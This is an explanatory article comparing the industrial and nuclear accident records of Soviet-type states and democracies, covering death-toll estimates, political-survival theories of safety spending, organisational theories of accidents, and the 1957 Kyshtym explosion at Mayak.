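# Industrial and nuclear safety records of Soviet-type and democratic states

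## What is being compared and how a safety record is measured

A country's industrial and nuclear safety record covers how often its reactors, chemical plants, launch sites and similar works have had accidents, how much harm the accidents did, and what the state changed afterwards. Researchers compare Soviet-type states with democracies to find out whether the political system affects that record. A Soviet-type state is a one-party state on the Soviet model, in which the party controls industry, the press and the courts. The USSR was the first, and the People's Republic of China also counts, although unlike the USSR it has a large private sector and foreign partners in its nuclear industry. A democracy is a state whose leaders can lose office in competitive elections and whose press and courts can act against them. "Regime type" means which of the two a state is.

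Many people expect democracies to have better safety records, since voters can punish a government that fails to prevent accidents. Political scientists argue more specifically that a leader with a small winning coalition (the supporters the leader needs to stay in office) has less reason to spend on safety for everyone. The most famous accidents only partly fit these expectations. The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened in the Soviet Union. But the worst chemical accident, at Bhopal in 1984, happened in democratic India, and the only other reactor accident with the highest severity rating, at Fukushima in 2011, happened in democratic Japan.

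| Case and date | Place | Regime | What failed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, September 1957 | Urals, USSR | Soviet-type | A tank of high-level radioactive waste exploded. | Unknown; the often-quoted 200 has no clear origin |
| Windscale, October 1957 | Cumberland, Britain | Democracy | A reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire. | None at once; estimates of about 100 later cancer deaths are in dispute |
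| R-16 missile, October 1960 | Baikonur, USSR | Soviet-type | A missile's engine ignited on the pad while crews worked around it. | Several dozen to more than 100 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Pennsylvania, US | Democracy | A relief valve stuck open and part of the reactor core melted. | No direct deaths |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | Madhya Pradesh, India | Democracy | Toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant. | 5,295 in official records; other estimates reach about 25,000 |
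| Challenger, January 1986 | Florida, US | Democracy | A seal in a booster rocket leaked and the space shuttle broke apart. | 7 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Ukraine, USSR | Soviet-type | A power surge destroyed a reactor during an electrical test. | 45 confirmed by 2005; 4,000 to 16,000 in the main projections |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Honshu, Japan | Democracy | A tsunami knocked out the cooling of three reactors and their cores melted. | 1 from radiation; 2,313 from the evacuation |
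| Taishan, 2021 | Guangdong, China | Soviet-type | The metal casing of a few fuel rods failed. | None reported |

Unlike the other cases, Taishan hurt nobody. It is relevant because it shows how a one-party state handled a small failure at a modern reactor.

### Why the death tolls differ

The numbers in the last column do not all measure the same thing, and Chernobyl is the clearest example. Its confirmed toll is small and fairly firm. According to *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), a review by UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, two workers died in the immediate aftermath and 28 more died of acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very high dose. By 2005, thyroid cancer had killed 15 people who were children or adolescents at the time of the accident. Doctors could identify each patient with radiation syndrome and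 diagnose the cause, but they cannot tell which later cancers Chernobyl caused, because radiation leaves no marker in a tumour. Any larger figure therefore has to come from a model.

The model multiplies the estimated average dose in a population by the number of people, which gives a collective dose, and then multiplies that by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. Doses are measured in sieverts, and an average European receives about a thousandth of a sievert (a millisievert) each year from natural background radiation. The risk figure comes mainly from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received large doses at once. To apply it to people who received tiny doses over decades, researchers usually assume that risk falls in proportion to dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk, which is called the "linear no-threshold" assumption. The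 OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* gives the standard value for the general population as 5% per sievert.

Cardis, Krewski and colleagues (2018), in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, set three such projections side by side:

| Population | People | Average dose | Predicted cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees, residents of the most contaminated zones | 600,000 | 66 millisieverts | 4,000 |
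| The same, plus residents of other contaminated areas | about 6 million | 14 millisieverts | 9,000 |
| Nearly all of Europe | about 570 million | 0.5 millisieverts | 16,000 |

The gap between "4,000 dead" and "16,000 dead" is mostly a difference in who is counted. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), the source of the widely repeated "up to 4000", covers only the 600,000 people with the highest exposure. The choice of risk figure matters too. The table's figures imply a risk of roughly 10% per sievert for the two smaller populations and a little under 6% for the European one. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, projected 40,000 deaths from a collective dose of 400,000 person-sieverts and a risk of 10% per sievert. At 5%, the same dose would give 20,000. Cardis and colleagues put a 95% uncertainty interval of 6,700 to 38,000 around their European figure, so even the WISE projection is only just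 above that range.

UNSCEAR declined to project any total for people who received low doses, citing "unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions". It found reasonable evidence that doses above 100 millisieverts raise cancer rates, but no conclusive evidence that much smaller doses do so in adults. Most residents of the contaminated areas received less than 30 millisieverts over twenty years. Some other models of low-dose risk include a threshold below which radiation does no harm. The US National Academy of Sciences committee whose models Cardis and colleagues used interpreted the evidence differently and concluded that even the smallest dose may carry a small risk.

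Cancer statistics are unlikely to settle how many people Chernobyl killed. According to WHO, about a quarter of people die of cancer anyway, so 4,000 extra deaths among 600,000 people would raise cancer deaths by only about 3%, which is hard to observe. Across Europe the predicted share is 0.01%. A cancer registry could therefore show no increase whether there were no extra deaths or 16,000. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* gives 300 to 500 deaths, but this is the author's own approximation and leaves out deaths in the general population, partly because a study in Ukraine found no higher cancer rates near the plant. That study seems to be weak support for leaving them out, because an increase could be too small to detect.

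Our World in Data's count of 2,314 deaths from Fukushima includes deaths from the evacuation, whereas the Chernobyl figures of 45 and 4,000 do not. The Japanese government has attributed one death, a worker's lung cancer, to radiation. The other 2,313 followed from the stress and disruption of evacuation, in a region that had also just suffered an earthquake and a tsunami. Soviet authorities and their successors moved some 350,000 people after Chernobyl, which WHO calls "deeply traumatic", but neither Chernobyl figure includes deaths from relocation. Comparing 2,314 with 45 therefore does not show that the Japanese accident was deadlier, because the two figures count different categories of death.

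The dispute over the Bhopal death toll is more about administration than science. The Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims* gives around 3,828 deaths on the day itself. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* reports that official records show 5,295 dead and 568,292 injured. A campaigner told Rediff (2011) that the state government had given the Supreme Court a death toll of 5,295 in one filing and 15,248 in another. Estimates near 25,000 draw on medical studies of deaths in later years. A free press and independent courts made the dispute public but did not resolve it in almost forty years.

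### The nuclear event scale

The nuclear industry has a measure of severity that does not depend on the number of deaths. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, a leaflet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it. Raters consider radiation doses and releases outside the plant, damage to the barriers inside it, and failures of the backup systems, even when no radioactive material escaped.

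An accident's level is therefore a poor guide to how many people it killed. Three Mile Island is at level 5 because its core was severely damaged, although hardly any radiation got out. The 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in which an abandoned radiotherapy source killed four people, is also at level 5. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at the top level, 7, as the Hong Kong Observatory notes, though Fukushima released only about a tenth as much radioactive material.

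The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is a poor guide to the safety records of regimes. It dates from 1990, so all ratings of earlier events are retrospective. It covers civil events, though the IAEA's leaflet on the scale includes Kyshtym and Windscale as examples, and both sites served weapons programmes. More important, the IAEA says that using INES to compare safety between countries is inappropriate, because events at level 2 and above are too few and countries differ in how readily they report minor ones. This reporting bias is worst in the data needed for a comparison with Soviet-type states.

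### How often, how much harm, and what the state learns

Arguments about regimes and safety tend to mix three separate questions: how often accidents happen, how much harm follows an accident, and whether the state learns from it. A regime could do well on one of these and badly on another.

Earthquakes help to isolate harm because no government affects how often they strike. Harvard University's *Soviet Disasters* compares the 1988 earthquake at Spitak, in Soviet Armenia, with one of similar intensity at Loma Prieta, California, a year later. Loma Prieta killed 63 people, while Spitak killed tens of thousands, in large part because of years of shoddy building. Armenia was also very poor, so the contrast is only suggestive.

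Some of Chernobyl's harm also came after the explosion. UNSCEAR counts more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 in 1986. A substantial fraction of these were due to contaminated milk that the authorities did not promptly keep from children. Japan moved much faster, widening its evacuation zone from 3 to 10 to 20 kilometres while the accident was still under way. But the evacuation itself caused harm, so a response cannot be judged by speed alone.

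The democracies have a mixed record of learning from accidents. A state that learns acts on precursor events, which are earlier, milder failures of the same kind that could have served as warnings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* argues that the United States greatly strengthened its regulator after Three Mile Island, that the Soviet Union did not learn from that accident, and that Japan learned from neither Three Mile Island nor Chernobyl. It adds that none of the three countries had an independent regulator when it licensed the reactors involved.

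The article also cites weak safety culture as a cause. Safety culture means the habits that determine whether an organisation puts safety ahead of output and whether bad news reaches senior managers. The term spread after Chernobyl. The idea is useful, but investigators usually diagnose a bad safety culture after an accident. Without separate evidence, such as ignored memos or punished engineers, the explanation is circular, because the accident is the only evidence of the culture that supposedly caused it.

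### What else varies with the regime

Even a clear difference between the safety records of Soviet-type states and democracies would not show that regime type caused it, because regime type is correlated with other things that affect safety. One is income, since enforcing safety rules costs money, and India in 1984 was far poorer than the United States or Japan. Another is the age of the technology. The Kyshtym tank and the Windscale reactor dated from the first years of the nuclear age, while Taishan's reactors are among the newest designs in operation. Military urgency, which also leads people to accept risks, was present at Kyshtym, Windscale and Baikonur, under both kinds of regime.

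State ownership is the hardest factor to separate from the political system, because the Soviet state owned every plant in the country. The United Nations University's *Stages of crisis management* argues that the political system "probably has little impact on crisis management", and that what matters is whether the responsible body is a company or a government, since a company is much easier to sue. Its best evidence is Windscale, which belonged to the British state. The government classified the results of the disaster for thirty years, on the grounds that publication might harm the alliance with the United States.

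This objection to the simple thesis is serious but overstated. The same text describes how Metropolitan Edison, the private company that ran Three Mile Island, also withheld bad news, so private ownership did not prevent concealment. It also treats all such concealments as alike, although the company's lasted hours or days and Britain's lasted decades. If regimes differ, it may be in how long they can conceal bad news.

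### What a list of disasters can and cannot show

Nobody can calculate an accident rate from the table of cases. A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of years reactors ran or rockets launched, and it must include plants where nothing went wrong. The table lists only cases where something did go wrong, and it leaves out unrecorded near misses and accidents that a government hid permanently.

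The small number of major accidents makes comparison harder still. Suppose a country has had one major reactor accident. If such accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. If two countries have had one accident each, either could therefore be many times safer than the other.

Leaving out dams could also change the result of a comparison between regimes. In 1975 the Banqiao dam collapsed in Henan, China. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials* cites official estimates of 171,000 direct and indirect deaths, more than the accepted tolls of every case in the table combined. The association is an industry body with an interest in showing that other energy sources are dangerous. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy*, this one event accounts for almost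 all of hydropower's death rate since 1965.

What individual cases can show is how information moved before and after the failure. Four questions bring that out, and they apply equally to a Soviet ministry and an American utility:

1. Was there an earlier warning? A precursor event counts, and so does an engineer's written objection.
2. Who knew of it? A warning that stayed on one desk points to a different fault from one that reached the top and changed nothing.
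3. Who investigated? A public inquiry publishes its findings, and the people who run it do not answer to the organisation under investigation. In an internal commission the responsible state or organisation investigates itself and controls what comes out.
4. How long did the public wait for a true account? This is the disclosure lag, and it runs until a substantially true account appears in public. A first announcement does not end it. The Soviet Union admitted within days that there had been an accident at Chernobyl, but on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' telling, Soviet experts' admission that the reactor's design had contributed came only in 1992. By that reckoning the lag was about six years.

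## What theories of political survival predict about accident prevention

Selectorate theory is the most explicit account of why a country's form of government should affect its spending on safety. It assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

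Under a directly elected president, S is roughly the adult population and W is half of it. In a British-style parliament, W can be as small as a quarter of S, because a prime minister needs only half the voters in half the districts (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*). For autocracies, the University of Chicago lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) give the party members as S and the central committee as W. In the Soviet Union, W was therefore a few hundred people out of many millions of party members.

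Leaders keep their supporters by providing public and private goods. Public goods, such as safer reactors, benefit everyone, while private goods, such as posts or contracts, go only to chosen supporters.

### From coalition size to safety spending

The simplest derivation is in the Chicago slides. A leader can buy one public good at price p, and it is worth 1 unit to every citizen. The leader can also make equal private payments to the W supporters, and keeps whatever is left of the budget. Suppose the leader sets aside an amount D to keep the supporters loyal. If all of it goes on private payments, each supporter gets D/W. If the leader buys the public good first, each gets (D − p)/W in payments plus 1 unit from the public good. Supporters prefer the public good when

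(D − p)/W + 1 > D/W, which simplifies to p < W.

The leader therefore provides the public good only if its price, p, is lower than the number of supporters, W. The good is worth buying for the country as a whole whenever p is lower than the total population, N. If the price is between W and N, a leader who wants to stay in power will not provide the good, even though it would benefit the country by more than it costs.

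Nobody knows which supporters a challenger for the leadership would keep after winning, so each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of ending up in the new coalition. If the challenger promises to spend the whole budget R on private payments, the promise is worth W/S × R/W, or R/S, to each member. If the challenger also promises the public good, which costs p, the promise is worth (R − p)/S + 1, which is higher whenever p < S. The challenger will therefore promise safety that costs more than W but less than S, while the incumbent won't provide it. The challenger still loses in this model, because the incumbent's supporters are sure of their payments and winning them over would be very expensive.

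When the winning coalition (W) is small and the selectorate (S) is large, the incumbent can hold power cheaply and keep most of the budget. A leader could spend this surplus on safer reactors out of concern for prestige or for the weapons programme. An autocracy's safety therefore seems to depend heavily on what its leader wants, and some of its plants could be very safe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a fuller model, in which the leader can buy any quantity of public and private goods and each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The leader chooses the mix at which the value of one more unit of the public good, divided by its price p, equals the value of one more unit of the private good, divided by W, because each of the W supporters has to receive the private good. A larger coalition makes private goods more expensive, so the mix shifts towards public goods. The model therefore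 predicts that a leader with a small coalition provides some safety, but less than a leader with a large one.

Real governments may not behave like this. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method in the theory's best-known tests biased the results by omitting variables.

### A worked example

Some invented figures show how the theory applies to a dangerous plant. Suppose that prevention costs 100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. A disaster would cost each exposed supporter the equivalent of 1 million in illness, death or lost property. Prevention is then worth 1% of 1 million, or 10,000 a year, to each exposed supporter. The leader could instead share out the 100 million, which would give each supporter 100 million / W. If all the supporters are exposed, they prefer prevention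 when

100 million / W < 10,000, that is, when W > 10,000.

If preventing accidents at a plant costs 100 million a year and a million people live nearby, each of whom it saves an expected 10,000 a year, the total saving is 10 billion, a hundred times the cost. But a ruler who depends on only 1,000 of those people can divide the 100 million among them instead. Each supporter would then get 100,000 in place of protection worth 10,000, and they will take the money. The ruler's survival depends only on what these supporters would gain from prevention, not on the savings to everyone else.

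If only 1% of the supporters live within reach of the plant, prevention is worth 100 a year to the average supporter and the threshold rises to 1 million. The exposed 1% would still prefer prevention once W passed 10,000, but the other 99% gain nothing from it and would take the money whatever the size of the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that all supporters have the same tastes, so their model can't be used to predict which group would prevail. The threshold of 1 million holds if supporters don't know who will end up living near a plant, or if the exposed can compensate the rest.

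The coalition's exposure to accidents therefore matters as well as its size, and a leader with few supporters can reduce their exposure by building the plant far from them. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012) argue in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* that a leader with a very small coalition could likewise let large areas flood without harming any cronies.

Democracies can have the same problem in a milder form. A threshold of 1 million is low for a national electorate of tens of millions, but a governing majority may have hardly any voters near a particular plant. Quiroz Flores and Smith cite research on Florida hurricanes in which storm intensity explained only about 49% of the variation in disaster relief, and much of the rest depended on political alignment and turnout. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that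 selectorate theory predicts more public goods in inclusive regimes only because of some peculiar modelling choices, and that leaders there may rely on club goods, which benefit one group and exclude others. Safety at a single plant looks more like a club good for the surrounding district than a public good for the nation. If they are right, a large coalition does not guarantee that leaders will care about that district.

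The other extreme is a disaster that spares nobody, where every supporter is exposed and each may lose far more. Suppose each supporter would regard it as equivalent to losing 100 million. Prevention is then worth 1 million a year to each of them, and the threshold falls to 100 supporters. The autocrat is less indifferent to this kind of disaster because the ruling group cannot avoid it. But the ruler still has no reason to count anyone else's losses, and a ruler with 50 supporters would still choose the payments.

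### Short terms and voters who cannot see prevention

The derivation assumes that supporters know what prevention is worth, but voters mostly don't. Suppose that prevention lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. Over a four-year term, a government that pays for prevention has about a 96% chance of seeing no disaster, and one that doesn't has about a 92% chance. Voters who judge by results will usually see no disaster under either government, whereas they can see a new hospital before the next election.

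Voters punish governments for disasters, sometimes indiscriminately. Quiroz Flores and Smith cite Achen and Bartels, who found that voters punish governments even for droughts and shark attacks. Indiscriminate punishment still gives a leader some incentive to prevent accidents, because voters can't punish a government for an accident that doesn't happen. But this incentive is weak. In the example, spending 400 million on prevention over four years lowers the government's risk of facing angry voters by slightly less than 4 percentage points, and the government could have spent that money on something popular.

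This account predicts that democracies will neglect prevention until an accident happens, then reform quickly while public attention is high. This is consistent with Healy and Malhotra's finding that American voters reward spending on relief but not on preparedness. In the worked example, if voters think prevention is worthless, a leader will not fund it, however large the coalition is.

### The autocrat who expects to stay

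Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, is more optimistic about dictators. He starts with a remark by a villager in southern Italy, who favoured monarchy because a king owns the country and fixes its problems, as the owner of a house fixes faulty wiring. Olson thought there was some truth in this. Unlike a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, a "stationary bandit" settles down and taxes the same people every year. He does better if they prosper, so he has a reason to protect them and provide public goods.

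How much an autocrat spends on public goods depends on his share of the national income. If he collects a third of any increase in income, he will keep spending until the last dollar raises national income by only three dollars. Olson calls this stake in the country's output an "encompassing interest".

This reasoning gives the opposite answer to selectorate theory for the invented plant. If the 10 billion a year in expected losses is lost income, a ruler who takes a third of national income saves about 3.3 billion by spending 100 million, so he pays for prevention, unlike the ruler with 1,000 supporters in the earlier calculation. The results differ because the simple selectorate model treats the budget as fixed, so a disaster doesn't reduce it, whereas Olson's autocrat draws his income from the output that a disaster would destroy. The Soviet state owned its plants and bore the cost of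 losing them, so Olson's assumption fits it rather well and implies that Soviet leaders should have had a strong interest in safe reactors.

Olson's autocrat has a limited interest in preventing accidents. He counts lost revenue, so the death of someone who pays no tax costs him little. He also spends heavily on military power and prestige, and Olson gives the Soviet Union as an example. If a weapons programme is urgent enough, he may value it more than the income an accident puts at risk.

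The autocrat must also expect to stay in power long enough to benefit. Suppose that the 100 million in the example is a single payment for a stronger reactor building that would last for decades. Supporters who expect to keep their places for twenty years would each gain 200,000, without discounting later gains, and the threshold falls from 10,000 supporters to 500. An autocrat who fears losing power within a year has little reason to pay for the building. Olson argues that many autocrats have short horizons, partly because dictatorships have no independent body that can ensure an orderly succession.

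He concedes that democratic leaders may have even shorter time horizons than the typical autocrat, but answers that in a secure democracy the courts enforce property and contract rights whoever is in office. A similar argument would apply to safety if courts could make a company pay for an accident decades after it skimped on precautions, or if a regulator's legal duties outlasted the government that created it.

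Olson's arithmetic also explains how democracies can fail. He estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, and so bears less than 1% of any national loss. It can therefore gain from a policy that costs society up to a hundred times the lobby's own gain. An industry of that size would have reason to resist a safety rule even if the accidents the rule prevented would cost society far more than compliance. One result may be regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to supervise.

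Some evidence goes against the claim that secure rulers provide more public goods. In *Political Life Cycles* (2026), Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita used data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019 and found that public goods decline the longer a leader has been in office. They argue that a new leader gradually replaces distrusted supporters, and that those who remain feel more secure and become more loyal, which lets the leader give everyone less. In 2002, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had derived the related result that incumbents need to spend less when their supporters are more patient, because patient supporters put more weight on the private payments they would lose by defecting.

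However, this evidence is a weak test of Olson's argument. The effect is small. Going from a leader's first year to the tenth lowers the public goods measure by about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with a difference of about two-fifths of a standard deviation between a fairly small coalition and a fairly large one. The effect is no longer statistically significant when Melnick and colleagues compare each leader only with the same leader in other years. Their measure is an expert rating of how equally political groups get access to public services, which is quite different from reactor safety. They also measure years already served, whereas Olson's argument is about how many more years a ruler expects to stay in power.

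### Bad news that does not reach the top

In all the arguments so far, the leader knows about the danger and decides whether to pay for prevention. The economist Amartya Sen's work on famine suggests that the leader may not know. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He explains this partly by information and partly by incentives. The argument about incentives resembles the point about exposure. Rulers never starve in a famine, so without elections or public criticism they face no penalty for failing to prevent one.

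China's famine of 1958–61 is the main example. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), it killed close to 30 million people, and the government kept to much the same policies for three years. Local party officials had every reason to send up rosy reports, and China's leaders believed them because there was no free press to contradict them.

A warning about a reactor could be lost in the same way. Suppose, in another invented example, that it has to pass through four officials to reach the leader, and that each passes on bad news 70% of the time. The leader then has only a 24% chance of hearing it. A newspaper with an independent 50% chance of bringing the fault to the leader's attention would raise that to 62%. Censorship removes the newspaper's warning and may also make officials less likely to pass on their own, because they have less fear that someone else will expose what they left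 out.

An autocrat who wants safe reactors and is secure enough to plan for the long term could therefore still fail to get them, because rulers cannot correct faults they have not heard about.

Sen's argument about famine probably applies less well to technology than it seems to. Hunger builds up over months and any reporter who visits a village can see it, but a design fault may be visible only to a few specialists, and a free press cannot report what they have not noticed or will not discuss. Sen's claim is disputed even for famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, challenges it with the Bihar famine of 1966–67, in democratic India, and notes that Sen's claim relies partly on assumptions about human motivation.

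The effects of information and coalition size are also hard to separate. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a free press, transparency and freedom of assembly as "coordination goods", because they help citizens to organise against the government. A leader who faces a threat of revolution can either placate people with more public goods or suppress these freedoms. Suppression harms the economy, so it suits leaders who have small coalitions and income from oil or foreign aid. A small coalition may weaken both the leader's incentive to prevent accidents and the flow of warnings. If small-coalition states have more accidents, that alone will not show whether weaker incentives or fewer warnings were responsible.

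Secret weapons plants in democracies can help distinguish the effects of secrecy from those of coalition size. A plant such as Windscale is run by a government that depends on a large coalition, but it gets little outside scrutiny. If such plants have safety records as poor as those in autocracies, that points to secrecy more than to coalition size as the cause.

### Technology and organisation

Two schools of sociology put much less weight on the political system. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He classified technologies by their complexity and by how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot follow. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly for anyone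 to stop and think. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with both properties, such as nuclear reactors and chemical plants, and that extra safety devices can increase the danger by adding complexity.

Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, while tight coupling calls for central control and strict procedure. No organisation, whether a Soviet ministry or an American utility, can fully provide both. On this view, plants of the same design should have similar accident records everywhere.

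The high-reliability school disagrees. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations trained constantly, had backup for people as well as for equipment, and encouraged staff to report their own mistakes. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. If safety depends on these habits, two plants of the same design in the same country could have very different records.

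Both schools have trouble with evidence. Perrow did not say what accident rate would refute his theory, and it is easier to judge a system too complex after it has failed. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records and did not compare them with organisations that had bad ones, so it is hard to know which habits prevented accidents. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near misses with American nuclear weapons. His evidence, which came from one of the most disciplined organisations in a democracy, gave more support to Perrow.

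Politics matters under both theories. Governments choose which technologies to build, and a regime that picks a more dangerous design will have more accidents even if Perrow is entirely right about the design. Politics can also shape an organisation's habits. Engineers are unlikely to report their own mistakes if they might go to prison for them, or if a missed production target would end their manager's career. The sharper dispute is whether regime type still matters when two plants have the same design and similar working habits.

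### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The most useful of the four questions from the case studies is who knew of the warning. If a leader heard a clear warning and did nothing, the problem was incentives, although the record may not show whether the cause was a small coalition, a short horizon or a more urgent military goal. If the warning reached only lower officials, information was at least part of the problem. But leaders also choose how much bad news they want to hear, so they can still be at fault for not knowing.

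Several of the observations below have other possible explanations. For example, plants near a capital may be safer because good engineers want to live there, and comparisons of accident rates are biased because secretive states underreport accidents.

| Observation | Account it would support | Account it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy protects plants near its elite far better than equally valuable plants in remote regions. | Selectorate theory | The stationary bandit, who loses revenue wherever a plant fails |
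| The leader received a clear warning, could afford the repair and did nothing. | Selectorate theory, or a short horizon | Blocked information |
| Engineers knew of a fault, and the leader acted as soon as word arrived. | Blocked information | Indifference due to a small coalition |
| Safety spending rises when an autocrat becomes more secure and falls when a succession is in doubt. | The stationary bandit | The finding that long-serving leaders provide less |
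| A democracy ignores a known risk for years and reforms soon after an accident. | Voters who cannot see prevention | Coalition size as a sufficient explanation |
| Secret plants in a democracy have worse records than open plants of similar design and age. | Blocked information | Coalition size as a sufficient explanation |
| Plants of the same design have similar accident rates under both kinds of regime. | Normal accidents | All the political accounts |
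| Plants of the same design in the same country have very different records. | High reliability | Normal accidents, and regime type as a sufficient explanation |

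## What opened archives show about accidents that were kept secret

Davies (2017), in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, notes that two plants that made plutonium for nuclear weapons, one Soviet and one British, had serious accidents within two weeks of each other in the autumn of 1957. Both governments withheld important documents for about thirty years. Comparing the two cases helps to separate the effect of military secrecy from that of the political system.

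### The explosion at Mayak

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the first Soviet plutonium plant. Its workers lived in Chelyabinsk-40, a closed city that appeared on no public map, so the accident is named after a nearby town, Kyshtym. To extract plutonium, the plant dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which left a highly radioactive liquid. Mayak stored this waste in steel tanks that could each hold 70 to 80 tons, set in concrete about eight metres underground. Radioactive decay heated the waste, so the tanks needed a constant flow of cooling water.

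In September 1957 the temperature control on tank 14 failed and too little cooling water reached it. The liquid boiled away, and the remaining salts heated to between 330 and 350°C. They contained nitrates, which supply oxygen, and acetates, which burn, so the dry mixture was explosive. It went off at about 4.20 pm on 29 September and threw a 160-ton concrete lid into the air. The explosion was chemical and involved no nuclear chain reaction.

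The tank held about 20 million curies of radioactive material (a curie is 37 billion decays per second). About 90% of it fell within five kilometres. The wind carried the other 2 million curies north-east over the next ten or eleven hours, across an area where 270,000 people lived. Most of them received light fallout. The officially contaminated zone, where strontium-90 was at least twenty times the lowest level surveyors could reliably detect, covered 1,000 square kilometres.

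According to Brown's *The Kyshtym Explosion*, the plant had no plan for a nuclear emergency, and its managers were away that day and were eventually found at the Moscow circus. But specialists from the plant measured radiation as far as 105 kilometres away that night. The next day, soldiers in protective suits arrived in the villages and told farmers to bury their harvest, and children helped with their bare hands.

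The evacuation was much slower:

| Time after the explosion | People moved | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 days | 1,100 | 3 |
| 250 days | 2,280 | 7 |
| 330 to 670 days | 8,300 | 12 |

About nine in ten of those who had to leave therefore stayed for eight months or longer. Inspectors took away contaminated food, but only 2–3% of the yearly supply. They had no legal limit to apply until May 1958. Some villagers kept grazing animals on closed land because they had no clean pasture and nobody had officially told them about the contamination.

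People in the closed city fared better than the farmers. Brown writes that 3,000 employees quit in the months after the explosion, and that managers spent 11 million rubles reassuring those who stayed and used the city's gates to keep contaminated vehicles out. This resembles what selectorate theory predicts, although plutonium workers did not choose Soviet leaders. The workers mattered because the weapons programme could not easily replace them, while it did not need the farmers in the same way.

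### How many people it killed

The widely copied claim that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness is unsupported. *Kyshtym disaster* (2020), a reposted encyclopedia article, gives 200 as an estimate of additional cancer cases, so someone may have mistaken projected cancers for early deaths. Doctors who examined the evacuees from the three nearest villages, and more than 2,000 other villagers, found lowered blood counts but no acute radiation syndrome. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency also reports no immediate casualties. However, Brown says several dozen people with radiation poisoning went to the local hospital. The villagers' examinations also did not cover the soldiers and prisoners near the blast, so some early deaths among them are possible.

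The best evidence on later harm comes from a study of 21,427 villagers over fifty years. The researchers attributed about 26 of the 1,039 deaths from solid cancers to radiation, with a statistical uncertainty ranging from almost none to about twice as many. They also lost track of roughly a third of the villagers, who moved away or whose fate is unknown, and did not include the clean-up troops. The study points to a much smaller toll than "hundreds", but only for the villages.

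Mayak's routine operation may have harmed people living nearby more than the 1957 explosion did. In *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023) estimate that the liquid waste released into the Techa River between 1949 and 1959 contained about 100,000 terabecquerels (2.7 million curies), compared with 74,000 (2 million curies) released into the air in 1957. The river waste exposed more than 30,000 people. According to the Environment & Society Portal, 17,245 workers also received excessive doses between 1948 and 1958. These exposures do not appear in lists of accidents because the plant was operating as its managers intended.

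There is little evidence of a warning about the tank itself. According to the Portal, nobody noticed the cooling failure, but other accounts say that it went unrepaired, which suggests that somebody knew. The ministry that ran Mayak set up an internal commission to investigate. The minister, Efim Slavsky, told the party's Central Committee that the chief culprits were the head of the radiochemical plant and its chief engineer, who had broken the rules for storing waste. The party leadership kept this explanation from the people living under the fallout.

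### How the story came out

Newspapers in the region attributed the strange colours in the sky to the northern lights. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident", and an Austrian newspaper reported it in 1959, but neither report drew much attention. The first account that did came from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist exiled in London. He mentioned the explosion in passing in *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), an article about why Soviet scientists had fallen out with their government.

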